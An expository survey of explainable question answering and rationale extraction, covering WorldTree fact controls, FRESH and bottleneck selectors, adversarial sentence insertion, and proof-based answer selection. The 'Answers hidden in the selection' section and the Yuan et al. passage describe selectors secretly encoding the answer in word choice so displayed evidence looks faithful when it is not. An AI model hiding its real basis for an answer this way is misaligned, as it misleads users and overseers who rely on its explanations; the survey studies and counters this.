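Content matters most when the model lacks the information. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) gave BERT fill-in-the-blank questions with relevant passages, and its accuracy on one set rose more than sevenfold. In *What Should Data Teach?* (2026), a language model answered questions about 435 facts that models had failed to predict in web text. Its first guess was right 45.1% of the time with the relevant passage, 19.3% with the key source masked and 11.7% with a shuffled context. With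 no passage, it was right 10.8% of the time on a subset of the questions. Text without the right content therefore helped very little, but the test favoured content because the models did not know these facts well.

### The missing WorldTree experiment

Nobody appears to have run these controls on answer predictors for WorldTree. Valentino and colleagues varied the ranking method and the number of facts, but always gave BERT real facts. They took the steadier results with unification as a sign that abstract facts, such as the one about friction and heat, contribute to the answers. That may be right, but better-ranked facts also contain different words and fewer distractors, which could explain the results too. Thayaparan and colleagues accepted that retrieved facts could function as an explanation, but still described BERT as inherently a black box.

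The experiment would be cheap. It could start from BERT-base with three facts per candidate, the setting that gained about ten points over no facts. A researcher would fine-tune new models in the same way on altered facts:

- **Random words**, with the same number of tokens as the real facts.
- **Facts from unrelated questions**, which are true school science but share few words with the question or candidate.
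- **Shuffled facts**, which keep the words and lose the order.
- **Matched distractors**, which share as many words with the question and candidate as the real facts do but do not help to explain the answer.

The lengths should match exactly, as they do in *Context or Knowledge* (2026), where each question comes with true, false and irrelevant documents of the same length. All four candidates must get the same treatment, since altered facts beside only one of them would give away which it was. The gain from real facts then divides into three parts:

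real − none = (random − none) + (shuffled − random) + (real − shuffled)

Each term is the accuracy of a model trained on that kind of input. The first part is the effect of having more text, the second of having the right words, and the third of having them in order. If the matched distractors did as well as the shuffled facts, word overlap would probably explain the second part.

Retraining shows where the gain comes from, but not how the original model uses its facts. To test this, the researcher would leave the model trained on real facts unchanged and edit only the test inputs. The most informative edit would reverse a fact while keeping its vocabulary, so that friction *lowers* the temperature of an object. If BERT relies on the fact's meaning, the probability it assigns to the two sticks answer should fall. If the probability stays the same, BERT may be matching words, or its stored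 knowledge about friction may be overriding the text. Replacing "friction" with an invented word throughout the question, candidates and facts would help distinguish these explanations, because BERT would have no stored knowledge about that word.

WorldTree's test set is large enough for this. When two conditions are tested on the same n questions, and exactly one of them is right on a share d of those questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is at most:

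SE = √(d / n)

With 1,240 questions and d at 0.2, this is about 1.3 percentage points. Chance differences between training runs would add to it, so each condition would need several random seeds. With five or more seeds, the experiment could reliably detect as little as three or four points of the ten-point gain.

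## What does it cost to show the model only the extracted evidence?

When BERT answers a WorldTree question, it receives the supporting facts along with the question and a candidate answer, but its prediction need not depend on the facts. A developer can limit this problem by giving the answer predictor only the sentences that the user will see, so that no other sentence in the document can influence the answer.

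In a select-then-predict model, a selector reads the whole text and picks out a rationale, and the answer predictor works from the rationale alone. The design suits tasks whose answer lies in a text, such as judging a review or answering a question about a passage. It would be less useful for WorldTree, which has no passage to withhold. The predictor would still have the question and the knowledge in its weights, which were enough for BERT-base to answer 42% of the test questions correctly without any facts.

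### Learning what to select

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a selector and a predictor together. One of their tasks was to predict, from a beer review, the reviewer's star rating for the beer's appearance. For a five-star rating, a good rationale would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The selector gives each word a probability of staying in the text. Training draws a random mask z from these probabilities, where zₜ is 1 if word t stays and 0 if it is removed. The predictor then estimates the rating from the remaining words.

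Nobody tells the selector which words are right. Training lowers this cost instead:

cost(z) = (ŷ(z) − y)² + λ₁ · Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ · Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here y is the true rating and ŷ(z) is the predictor's estimate. The λ₁ term penalises every word kept, and the λ₂ term penalises each switch between kept and dropped words, which favours phrases. In the beer experiments λ₂ was twice λ₁, so the penalty was 7λ₁ for three adjacent words in the middle of a review and 15λ₁ for three scattered words. The method kept 14% of the words for appearance, and 96% of those came from sentences that people had marked as describing appearance, compared with 81% of the words chosen by attention weights.

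The mask makes training difficult. Training normally adjusts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, but a word is either in or out, so a small adjustment to the selector usually leaves the mask and the error unchanged. Nor can a program average over all the masks, because a review of 145 words, the average length, has 2¹⁴⁵ of them. Lei and colleagues therefore sampled a few masks and estimated the gradient for the selector's weights, θ, as the average of:

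cost(z) · ∂ log p(z | x) / ∂θ

This makes masks with low loss more likely and masks with high loss less likely. But each mask gets only one loss value, which does not show which of its words helped. A useful phrase can become less likely to be selected because it appeared with ten useless words. The predictor is also learning from these masks, so the loss for any one mask keeps changing.

In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the method with BERT and found it very unstable. On SST, a set of short sentences from movie reviews, one version scored from 47 to 84 out of 100 depending on the random seed. The models also tended to select either the whole text or none of it.

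### FRESH

Jain and colleagues' own method, FRESH, avoids sampling by training the parts separately:

1. Fine-tune a BERT-type model on the full texts and their correct labels.
2. Use this model to score every token. One version uses the attention weights between the start marker and each token. Another uses gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a token's vector changed.
3. Cut out a fixed share of each text, either the highest-scoring tokens or the unbroken span with the highest total.
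4. Fine-tune a new model on the extracts alone, with the same labels.
5. For a new text, make the extract in the same way and let the model from step 4 answer.

The scores do not have to be faithful to the model that produced them, because the user learns only which words the final model received. Attention weights are therefore acceptable here, even though they did little better than random words in DeYoung and colleagues' deletion test. If the task includes a question, the final model receives that too.

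The table shows macro F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each label and averages those scores. It can be read much like accuracy. In Evidence Inference, the model predicts what effect a treatment had in a medical trial, and in AG News it predicts the topic of a news item. The word counts are estimates from average text lengths, and each method's figure is for its best version.

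| Dataset | Share kept | Words kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 30% | 220 | 95 | 94 | 87 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 60 | 68 | 67 | 64 |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 35 | 73 | 68 | 53 |
| AG News | 20% | 6 | 94 | 91 | 92 |
| SST | 20% | 3 | 90 | 81 | 74 |

FRESH lost one point on the long movie reviews and nine on SST, where it kept about three words of each sentence. But most of the loss on SST came from choosing the wrong words. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, ran FRESH on SST with the same 20% limit. Choosing words by attention weights again scored 81, but choosing them by attention weights multiplied by their gradients scored 88, about two points below the full text.

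### How accuracy changes with length

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) measured accuracy at two extract lengths. The model had to classify beer reviews as positive or negative about the beer's appearance, and about half were positive.

| Share of words kept | Random words (%) | Lei and colleagues' method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.7 | 82.1 |
| 20% | 72.3 | 83.9 |
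| 100% | 87.6 | 87.6 |

With no words, accuracy would be about 50%, so the best tenth of the review adds 32 points, the next tenth adds about 2, and the remaining four-fifths together add fewer than 4. A designer can therefore shorten a long extract with little loss of accuracy until the cuts reach the few phrases that matter.

For some texts, scores level off with even fewer words. Chrysostomou and Aletras kept only 2% of the words in IMDB's movie reviews and still scored 87.9, compared with 91.1 for the full text. Selection can even improve results when the text is full of irrelevant detail. Lei and colleagues searched a forum about the Ubuntu operating system for similar questions and reached a MAP of 54.6 with 12% of the words and 55.6 with 33%, compared with 53.0 for the full body of each question. That comparison favors the selector, though, because the selector could also take words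 from the titles, which scored 60.0 on their own.

### Selecting sentences to answer questions

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, selected whole sentences and set the desired length directly. An information bottleneck is a compressed version of an input that keeps as little information about the input as possible while still predicting the answer. In their version the compressed input is a subset of the sentences, and training minimises the average over sampled subsets of:

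loss = −log q(y | selected sentences) + β · Σⱼ KL(pⱼ, π)

KL(p, π) = p · log(p / π) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p) / (1 − π))

The predictor gives the correct answer a probability q, the selector keeps sentence j with probability pⱼ, and π is the share of sentences the designer wants to keep. If π is 0.2, a sentence the selector keeps with probability 0.2 adds no penalty, one it is certain to drop adds a penalty of 0.22β, and one it keeps with probability 0.9 adds 1.15β. Keeping a sentence with near certainty is worthwhile only if it improves the prediction by more than the penalty. During training, Paranjape and colleagues also replaced the strict choice between 0 and 1 with numbers in between, so that ordinary gradients could reach the selector.

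They tested the method on five of the datasets in DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark, including FEVER, where a model decides whether a passage supports or refutes a claim. The predictor always received the question or claim in full.

| Dataset | Full text | Selected sentences | Selected, with human marks for 25% of training examples | Human-marked text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.5 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 91.8 |
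| MultiRC | 66.8 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 76.6 |
| Movie reviews | 91.0 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 97.0 |
| BoolQ | 65.6 | 65.2 | 63.4 | 85.9 |
| Evidence Inference | 52.1 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 71.7 |

Models that received only the human-marked text (last column) did better than models that received everything, so withholding the rest of the text does not in itself hurt performance. Performance drops mainly when the selector misses the evidence. The scores in the last column may be inflated, since the annotators could have given away the answer by what they marked. On Evidence Inference, a word-matching filter had also shortened the articles beforehand, and only 51.8% of the resulting passages contained any marked evidence.

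Training the selector on human-marked sentences nearly closed the gap on FEVER and MultiRC, but it helped little on movie reviews and Evidence Inference and lowered the score on BoolQ. Jain and colleagues likewise found that adding human annotations to FRESH helped slightly on Evidence Inference and not at all on MultiRC.

*Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) removes the separate selector. The system splits a document into sentences, and BERT answers the question once from each sentence and once with no sentence. The system returns the answer with the highest confidence and uses its sentence as the rationale. Training weights the error for each sentence by BERT's confidence, so the total error falls when BERT assigns high confidence to the sentences that lead to correct answers.

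Without training on human marks, a model shown only the extracted evidence got 90.1% right on FEVER, compared with 90.2% for an ordinary BERT. On MultiRC it got 66.8%, compared with 67.7% for BERT. On movie reviews, where guessing would get 50%, it got only 60.6%, compared with 90.1% for BERT. A review often contains both praise and complaints, and the single most confident sentence may come from either. Training with human marks raised the movie review figure to 85.8%, still below BERT.

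The small loss on MultiRC is only limited evidence that extracts are enough. MultiRC questions are supposed to require at least two sentences, so a system that uses one should do much worse than a model that reads the whole passage. But the ordinary BERT probably wasn't combining sentences much either, as Trivedi and colleagues found for XLNet on HotpotQA. Jain and colleagues also asked people to judge MultiRC answers from extracts alone. These judges were right 69% of the time with FRESH's unbroken spans, 65% with random spans and 87% with human-marked text. With 100 examples per method, the difference between FRESH and random spans could easily be chance.

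The model loses almost no accuracy when a short part of the text settles the answer and the selector can find it, as on FEVER, or when a long text states its verdict many times, as a movie review does. The loss is also near zero when the full-text model uses the text poorly. The model loses much more when the limit leaves only a few words, when the answer depends on weighing sentences against each other, or when the selector is unreliable.

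A system can show extracts without this loss of accuracy if its predictor is not restricted to them. In *FiD-Ex* (Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues, 2020), the language model T5 reads the whole passage, writes its answer and then writes the numbers of the supporting sentences. It scored 92.5% on FEVER, 78.7% on MultiRC and 97.5% on movie reviews, well above the bottleneck model. Much of the difference comes from using T5, a different model, and from reading longer texts. Reading six chunks of a movie review instead of one raised FiD-Ex's accuracy from 89% to 97%.

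FiD-Ex outputs its evidence as sentence numbers, so it cannot fabricate the wording. But it outputs these numbers after processing the whole input and generating its answer, so the answer may not have depended on those sentences.

### Answers hidden in the selection

Restricting the predictor to the extracted text does not guarantee a faithful explanation either. Yu and colleagues describe a selector that keeps only the first word of every negative text and only the last word of every positive one. A predictor can learn to tell the two cases apart and classify every text correctly. The extract is very short and is all the predictor used, but it doesn't explain the answer, because the selector determined the answer from the whole text and encoded it in the choice of word.

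They then built a selector that could do this more easily. An ordinary classifier predicts the label from the full text, and the selector receives that prediction along with the text. On sentences about a beer's appearance, the predictor scored 87.0% from about eight words, compared with 87.1% for the full text, so the restriction seemed to have almost no effect on performance.

But a separate classifier scored 85.8% using only the words the selector left out, so most of the useful text was outside the extract. For a review that compared a cloudy beer to swamp water, the selector kept only "looks", "no", "no" and a full stop. A designer who compared only accuracy would have preferred this system to Lei and colleagues' method, which scored 81.4% with its extracts and 74.6% with the leftover words.

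Yu and colleagues' repair adds a third network, which tries to predict the answer from the leftover words. Training penalises the selector unless this network does worse than the main predictor by a margin h:

penalty = max(0, L(selected) − L(leftover) + h)

With the penalty, the extract left out less of the evidence: accuracy from the leftover words fell from 85.8% to 73.6%. Accuracy from the extract fell by less than two points, from 87.0% to 85.3%. When human readers saw only the leftover words, they said the words were not enough to judge by in 54% of their answers, compared with 44% for Lei and colleagues' method.

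The repair is incomplete, because 73.6% is still far above the 51.3% that the third network scored with no words. It also does little about one-sided selection. If a review contains both praise and complaints, a selector that has already classified the review as positive can pass along only the praise. Every quoted word is then relevant, but the user does not see the complaints. Something similar may have happened when Paranjape and colleagues' system called a review of the sequel to *Babe* positive. It relied on sentences that praised the original film or mentioned good reviews, although the reviewer disliked the sequel.

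FRESH fixes the extracts before the second model starts training, so the two models cannot adapt to each other and are less likely to develop a private code. The second model could still learn from patterns in the extracts that reflect the first model's prediction. Jain and colleagues accept that their guarantee covers which words the second model received, not why the selector chose them or how the second model used them.

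Glockner and colleagues' single-sentence system goes further, because no part of it reads the whole document at once. BERT's answer from a sentence is the same whether or not the system selects that sentence, so no part can determine the answer first and then encode it in the choice of words. Reading only one sentence at a time is also why the system does poorly on movie reviews.

### Attacks and new domains

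A selector could also protect the predictor from misleading text by leaving it out. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested this by adding a sentence to each text that resembled evidence but did not change the correct answer. They added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to the text for the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married, and "The tea looks horrible" to a positive beer review.

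The table compares an ordinary BERT with Paranjape and colleagues' bottleneck model, which was trained without human-marked evidence. SQuAD is a set of questions whose answers are phrases in a passage.

| Dataset | Full text: before attack | Full text: after | Bottleneck: before attack | Bottleneck: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 | 77.9 | 87.8 | 82.6 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 | 63.0 | 65.4 | 63.6 |
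| SQuAD | 87.2 | 59.1 | 77.1 | 56.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 | 59.5 | 93.8 | 88.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 | 79.3 | 94.0 | 59.3 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that the bottleneck's score usually fell by less. The score after the attack matters more for choosing a system, and the bottleneck's was clearly higher only on FEVER and beer reviews. On SQuAD it lost fewer points but ended up lower because it had started ten points behind.

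The results depend on whether the selector picks text from the added sentence. The hotel task was to judge cleanliness, and when the added sentence described a car as "dirty" or "clean", the selector kept that adjective 98.5% of the time. The predictor then had little other text to offset it. A bottleneck can therefore make an attack more effective, because the misleading text makes up more of the predictor's input.

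Training the selector on human-marked sentences made it more vulnerable to attack. On MultiRC it found more of the marked evidence, but it also picked the attack sentence 59% of the time instead of 36%. It had probably learned from the human marks to favour sentences that resemble the question, as the attack sentences did. Chen and colleagues had more success with a method that needs no human marking. They inserted random Wikipedia sentences into the training texts and trained the selector to avoid them, which raised the bottleneck's score on attacked FEVER examples from 82.6% to 87.0%.

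Chrysostomou and Aletras tested FRESH and HardKuma on a different kind of text from their training data, such as restaurant reviews after training on movie reviews. HardKuma is a jointly trained select-then-predict model built on an older type of network. Its results did not differ significantly from those of its full-text counterpart in 9 of 12 tests. The same was true of FRESH in 5 of 12 tests with its better scoring methods. However, five runs per model may be too few to detect a difference of a few points.

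FRESH's results also varied on new material, where selecting evidence gave no general advantage. A version trained on SST scored 88.1 on Yelp's business reviews, compared with 87.9 for the full text. A version trained on Yelp scored 59.3 on SST, compared with 86.8 for the full text.

### Why BERT can select worse than a smaller network

Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, report that a better language model was a worse selector under joint training. They compared BERT with a GRU, a small older network that reads one word at a time, on beer reviews. With Lei and colleagues' method, the overlap between the selected words and those marked by people was 41.8 out of 100 for a one-layer GRU and 32.0 for BERT. With three later methods, BERT scored about 11 to 15 points lower than the GRU.

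In 48% of the test reviews, BERT predicted the correct label from an extract that had almost nothing in common with the human-marked words and was at least 30% punctuation or words such as "the" and "of". We would expect this if the selector were signaling the answer to BERT through its choice of words and punctuation.

Yuan and colleagues trace the problem to self-attention, which mixes information between tokens in every layer until the vectors in a sentence are very similar. The selector then has trouble distinguishing an informative word from a comma. They use BERT's earlier layers as the selector, discard irrelevant tokens along the way, and use the later layers as the predictor. During training, the full text also helps guide the predictor. They report up to 17% higher overlap with human-marked words than earlier methods with pre-trained models, and up to 9% higher than methods with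 GRUs. This higher overlap makes the extracts more plausible but doesn't show that they are more faithful.

The mixing also affects faithfulness. If BERT encodes a whole review, its vector for "color" may contain information from the sentence about swamp water. A predictor given that vector could use information that the user believes the selector removed. The predictor is limited to the selected words only if it encodes them from scratch, as it does in FRESH.

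## Can the explanation itself decide the answer?

Even when a neural network is restricted to the displayed evidence, users still don't know how it uses that evidence. Some researchers have instead moved the decision out of the network and into programs that build an explanation for every candidate answer, score each explanation with an explicit formula, and return the candidate whose explanation scores highest. The answer therefore depends on the combined score of the displayed facts. This method is a form of abduction, or inference to the best explanation, which a doctor uses when choosing the illness that best accounts for a patient's symptoms.

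### Scoring a graph of facts

ExplanationLP, by Thayaparan and colleagues, is the constraint solver that stayed accurate with 30 facts per candidate when BERT did not. It uses two kinds of facts. Abstract facts state the science that a question tests, such as "friction raises the temperature of an object". Grounding facts connect the question's words to the general terms in abstract facts, such as "a stick is an object".

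For each candidate, the program draws a graph. One node is the question with the candidate answer, the other nodes are retrieved facts, and an edge joins any two nodes that share a word. The solver then looks for the part of the graph with the highest total:

Ω = a · Σᵢ wᵢ · relevanceᵢ + b · Σⱼ vⱼ · overlapⱼ

The first sum runs over the chosen facts and uses the retriever's scores. The second runs over the edges between chosen nodes and measures shared words. The weights w and v depend only on the type of fact or edge, so there are nine numbers to set, including a and b.

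The solver's selection must include the question, and every chosen fact must share a word with another chosen node. The number of abstract facts is limited, and a grounding fact is allowed only if it links the question to an abstract fact or links two abstract facts. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a sum under such limits, finds the best selection. Thayaparan and colleagues set the nine weights with Bayesian optimisation, which tries some settings, estimates from the results how accuracy depends on them, and picks the next setting to try.

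For the question about the two sticks, suppose the solver selects three facts: a stick is an object, friction is a force, and friction raises the temperature of an object. The two grounding facts share "stick" and "force" with the question, and they share "object" and "friction" with the temperature fact. On edges of these types, any shared word counts as an overlap of 1. The weights learned on WorldTree were 0.98 for an edge from the question to a grounding fact and 0.14 for an edge from a grounding fact to an abstract one, with b at 0.80. The edges therefore contribute:

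0.80 × (2 × 0.98 + 2 × 0.14) = 1.79

The learned relevance weights were 0.36 for grounding facts and 0.03 for abstract facts, with a at 0.76. If the retriever's scores were 0.5 for each grounding fact and 0.1 for the temperature fact (invented numbers), the facts themselves would add:

0.76 × (0.36 × 1.0 + 0.03 × 0.1) = 0.28

The total is 2.07, and the program would compare it with the totals for the other three candidates.

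Anyone can check this arithmetic, which is an advance on BERT. But about three-quarters of the total comes from the words "stick" and "force" appearing in the question. The solver counts connections between words and has no representation of what the temperature fact means, even though a reader sees an argument about physics. The score would be almost the same if the store instead contained the statement that friction *lowers* the temperature of an object, or most other statements about friction and objects.

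Thayaparan and colleagues call ExplanationLP fully explainable, but regard BERT as a black box even with retrieved facts. They are right about where ExplanationLP's score comes from, but that doesn't show that the solver uses the facts as a reader would.

Accuracy did not suffer in tests of ExplanationLP. When unification ranked the abstract facts, it scored between 54% and 56% with 20 to 50 facts per candidate, compared with 47% for BERT-large without facts. It also discarded many distractors. At 40 facts, the abstract facts it selected had an F1 of 43.88 against the gold explanations, compared with 21.08 for the retriever's full list.

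### The price of deciding by score

The case-based solver from Valentino and colleagues uses a simpler sum. A fact earns points for resembling the question and candidate answer, for appearing in the explanations of similar past questions, and for being connected through shared concepts to many parts of the question. The solver adds up the scores of the best few facts for each candidate and picks the candidate with the highest total. With two main facts per candidate, it answered 55.17% of WorldTree's test questions correctly. Without the past explanations, accuracy fell to 43.46%.

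Since the facts decide the answer, a bad explanation is a sign of bad reasoning. One question was which activity a drought would harm most. The solver correctly chose farming, but its main fact was that farming changes the environment, which reverses cause and effect. A user who reads this can tell that the answer was right by luck. The same fact beside an answer from BERT would reveal much less, because BERT's answer might not have depended on it.

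A good explanation is weaker evidence that the answer is correct. The main fact came from the gold explanation for 81.25% of the solver's correct answers, but also for 31.71% of its wrong ones. When the solver identified a rock by its size, for instance, the main fact was true and relevant, but it contributed to the wrong answer by scoring higher than the facts for the right candidate.

RoBERTa-large scored 63.48% when given the solver's facts, about 8 points higher than the solver itself. The gap is roughly four times the standard error of such a difference. It is the cleanest available estimate of the accuracy lost by letting the explanation decide the answer, because the questions and facts are the same and only the method of deciding differs. RoBERTa may have done better by making better use of the facts or by drawing on parametric knowledge. The experiment does not show which, and if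 RoBERTa drew on parametric knowledge, the facts would be a worse explanation of its answers.

### Training an encoder through the constraints

ExplanationLP could tune nine numbers but not a neural network, because its all-or-nothing choice of facts leaves no gradient to train on, just as Lei and colleagues' choice of words did. Thayaparan and colleagues removed this obstacle in Diff-Explainer by letting the solver select a fact partially. The original problem is to maximise:

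Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ · yᵢ · yⱼ, with every yᵢ either 0 or 1

Here yᵢ records whether node i is in the selection, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between two nodes. Diff-Explainer replaces each product yᵢ · yⱼ with an entry Yᵢⱼ of a matrix and maximises:

Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ · Yᵢⱼ, with Y − diag(Y) · diag(Y)ᵀ ⪰ 0

The condition, called positive semi-definiteness, keeps the entries of Y near values that a real selection could produce. The diagonal of Y gives each node a share between 0 and 1. The relaxed problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. The optimal solution can also shift gradually as the edge weights change.

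The edge weights combine shared words with the similarity between sentence vectors from a transformer. All the candidates for a question are in one graph, and their shares must add up to 1. Suppose the solver gives the correct answer, two sticks, a share of 0.4 and a wrong candidate 0.6. Training computes how each edge weight affected those shares and adjusts the transformer to move the sticks' vector closer to those of the facts that support them. The next time the solver runs, it favours the sticks under the same constraints.

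Diff-Explainer scored 71.48% on WorldTree, compared with 62.57% for the same constraints with a fixed encoder and 59.32% for BERT-large with retrieved facts. The comparison with BERT doesn't isolate the effect of the constraints, because Diff-Explainer started from a different encoder, already trained to compare sentences, and its best version also learned from gold explanations. Without those explanations, it still reached 69.73%. The case-based experiments used other encoders and retrievers, so this result doesn't contradict the 8-point drop found there. Diff-Explainer also needed many facts to do well, and transformers beat it when each candidate had only a few.

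Its top-ranked fact belonged to the gold explanation for 56.77% of the development questions. If those questions were about as hard as the test questions, the top-ranked fact must have come from outside the gold explanation for at least a fifth of the right answers.

Diff-Explainer answered 42.95% of ARC's Challenge questions correctly. UnifiedQA, a language model trained on many question-answering datasets, had already reached 81.14%. Most of that gap probably reflects training data and model size, since BERT-large trained only on ARC got 35.11%. Even so, choosing the explainable solver over the opaque UnifiedQA at the time meant giving up about 38 percentage points of accuracy.

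### What the graph leaves out

ExplanationLP's nine weights are easy to interpret. For instance, the weight for overlap between two grounding facts was −0.99, which pushes the solver towards facts that cover different parts of the question. Diff-Explainer gets much of each edge weight from a neural network. A user can see that the friction fact had a strong link to the sticks, but not why the network placed their vectors close together. Training could even give a likely-looking candidate a vector close to many facts, in which case the network's bias towards that candidate would determine which facts were selected.

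Other systems display a graph as the explanation, but a second component influences the answer without using the graph. *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering* (Aglionby and Teufel, 2022) examines two of them, QA-GNN and MHGRN. In both, RoBERTa encodes the question and a candidate answer, a separate network encodes a graph of up to 200 concepts from ConceptNet, and a final layer combines the two results into a score. The explanation consists only of links from the graph, so it can't show what RoBERTa's encoding of the text contributed to the score.

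Aglionby and Teufel gave each question a graph that belonged to a different question and retrained the models. They repeated the experiment without passing RoBERTa's vector to the final layer, and again with RoBERTa's weights frozen so that it could not learn the task. The table gives accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, and OpenBookQA, whose questions combine a science fact with common knowledge.

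| Model | CommonsenseQA: right graph | CommonsenseQA: wrong graph | OpenBookQA: right graph | OpenBookQA: wrong graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | 70.3 | 69.7 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| QA-GNN, final layer cut off | 64.7 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| QA-GNN, RoBERTa also frozen | 30.5 | 19.5 | 40.7 | 25.3 |
| MHGRN | 69.7 | 69.1 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| MHGRN, final layer cut off | 24.7 | 19.6 | 42.6 | 32.0 |
| MHGRN, RoBERTa also frozen | 24.5 | 19.8 | 41.0 | 36.0 |

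The original models did as well with irrelevant graphs as with the right ones. Because Aglionby and Teufel retrained the models, this result shows that the models did not need the graph, which is slightly weaker than showing that they ignored it when it was useful. The result is still a poor basis for presenting the graph as the reason for an answer. Forcing QA-GNN to rely on the graph lowered its score by 22 points on OpenBookQA and 40 on CommonsenseQA. These drops are far larger than the 8-point drop in the case-based experiment, perhaps because the ConceptNet graphs often lacked the information the questions required.

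### Choosing the answer with the best proof

A connected graph shows which facts belong together but not what follows from them. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a format that shows these conclusions. In an entailment tree, two or more facts support an intermediate conclusion, which combines with other facts until the tree reaches the question and answer restated as a sentence. A step counts as valid if a person would typically draw the conclusion, which is a looser standard than formal logic. Annotators spent about 600 hours writing the dataset, EntailmentBank, which contains 1,840 trees for ARC questions, built mostly from WorldTree facts.

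Dalvi and colleagues trained T5 to write such trees for answers already known to be correct. It reproduced the annotators' tree perfectly 35.3% of the time when given exactly the right facts, 25.6% when distractors were added, and 2.9% when a retriever had to find the facts. The scoring was strict, and human judges accepted 58% of a sample from the easiest task. But some mistakes were serious. For a question about whether a person can see someone in a dark room, the model picked the right facts but concluded that the person can be seen, contradicting the answer it was supposed to support. Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner*, retrieved facts one step at a time and reported a gain of around 300% in fully correct trees.

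None of those trees decided an answer. In Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark's *Entailer* (2022), they do. The system turns each candidate into a statement and asks a T5 model to write premises that would support it. The same model then estimates the probability that each premise is true and that the step is valid. For a statement N with premises pᵢ:

proof score(N) = s(p₁) · s(p₂) · … · s(step)

Suppose Entailer's model gives "a suit of armor conducts electricity" a probability of 0.60 without a proof. It gives 0.98 to the premise that armor is made of metal, 0.97 to the premise that metals conduct electricity, and 0.95 to the inference from these premises to the conclusion. The last three of these invented numbers multiply to 0.90, so the proof raises the model's confidence in the statement. Entailer can expand each premise in the same way, and it keeps an expansion only if the score rises.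 It then picks the candidate answer with the best proof.

Entailer scored 75.2% on OpenBookQA when it chose answers by their proofs, the same as when it judged the candidates directly. But on 51 of the 500 questions the direct answer was right and the proof-based answer was wrong, so the reverse must have happened about as often. Tafjord and colleagues also tried taking whichever answer the model was more confident in, direct or proof-based. Accuracy hardly changed, and for 16.8% of the questions the chosen answer was no longer the one with the best proof.

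Six people judged proofs for 100 correct answers and found that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of them, compared with 34% for explanations from an earlier system that wrote them separately. But a proof doesn't always show how the model reached its decision. About a fifth of the 51 spoiled answers had a premise that nearly repeated the conclusion, so the proof's score was mostly the model's direct opinion of that conclusion. The proofs also don't show why the model considers a premise true. Generating proofs up to three levels deep can take around 360 seconds per question.

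Entailer's premises come from the model's own parametric knowledge, so they may be false. *NELLIE* (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2022) required every branch of a proof to end in a sentence from WorldTree's store or from the question itself. For the sticks, it set out to prove that the frictional force between two sticks raises their temperature. It found the fact that friction raises the temperature of an object, then had to show that friction is the force between two sticks moved against each other. It proved this from the facts that friction occurs when the surfaces of objects move against each other and that a stick is a kind of object. The proof is nearly the argument the annotators intended, and in *NELLIE* it determines the score.

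Weir and colleagues compared the systems on WorldTree, taking the first two results from earlier papers:

| System | Facts come from a store | Shows how steps follow | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExplanationLP | Yes | No | 62.6 |
| Diff-Explainer | Yes | No | 71.5 |
| Entailer, 3 billion weights | No | Yes | 45.2 |
| Entailer, 11 billion weights | No | Yes | 73.2 |
| NELLIE, 3 billion weights | Yes | Yes | 71.4 |

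NELLIE seems to have made up for its much smaller model by grounding its proofs in the store. Its answers also depend on what the store contains, so a user who notices a missing fact can add it and may get a different answer. When Weir and colleagues added common-knowledge statements for OpenBookQA, NELLIE's accuracy rose by 11% to 12% with no further training.

However, true facts do not guarantee a true conclusion. NELLIE "proved" that planting a tree harms an ecosystem because planting trees is a human activity and human activity can have a negative effect. The neural networks that check whether each step follows accepted this one. When Weir and colleagues inspected 50 proof trees for correct answers, they found 39 fully acceptable. For most of the questions NELLIE got wrong, it found no proof of the right answer.

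### Replacing the judge with a formal checker

A program that checks formal logic would have rejected the proof about planting trees, because "can have a negative effect" does not mean that every human activity has one. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to translate explanations into logic for Isabelle/HOL, a system that checks mathematical proofs. If Isabelle finds no proof, the language model gets the failed step and revises the explanation. If Isabelle finds a proof, the method discards every fact that the proof did not use.

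Of 100 sampled WorldTree explanations, at most 9% passed at the first attempt with any of four language models. After up to ten rounds of revision, 73% passed with the best model, DeepSeek-V3. The low initial rate is probably due to both faulty translations and gaps in the explanations, which annotators wrote for people who can fill them in. The system is given the conclusion in advance and revises the explanation until the conclusion follows, so a pass verifies an argument for the answer without showing how any model chose that answer.

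*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) gives proof checking a more direct role in choosing answers to mathematics problems. A language model proposes several answers to a problem, and another program turns each into a statement in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A prover then tries to prove the statements. The procedure is the same as Entailer's, but the check is far stricter because Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid. *VeriCoT* (2025) applies a similar test to a language model's written reasoning. It translates each step into logic and uses the Z3 solver to check that the step follows from stated premises and does not contradict earlier steps.

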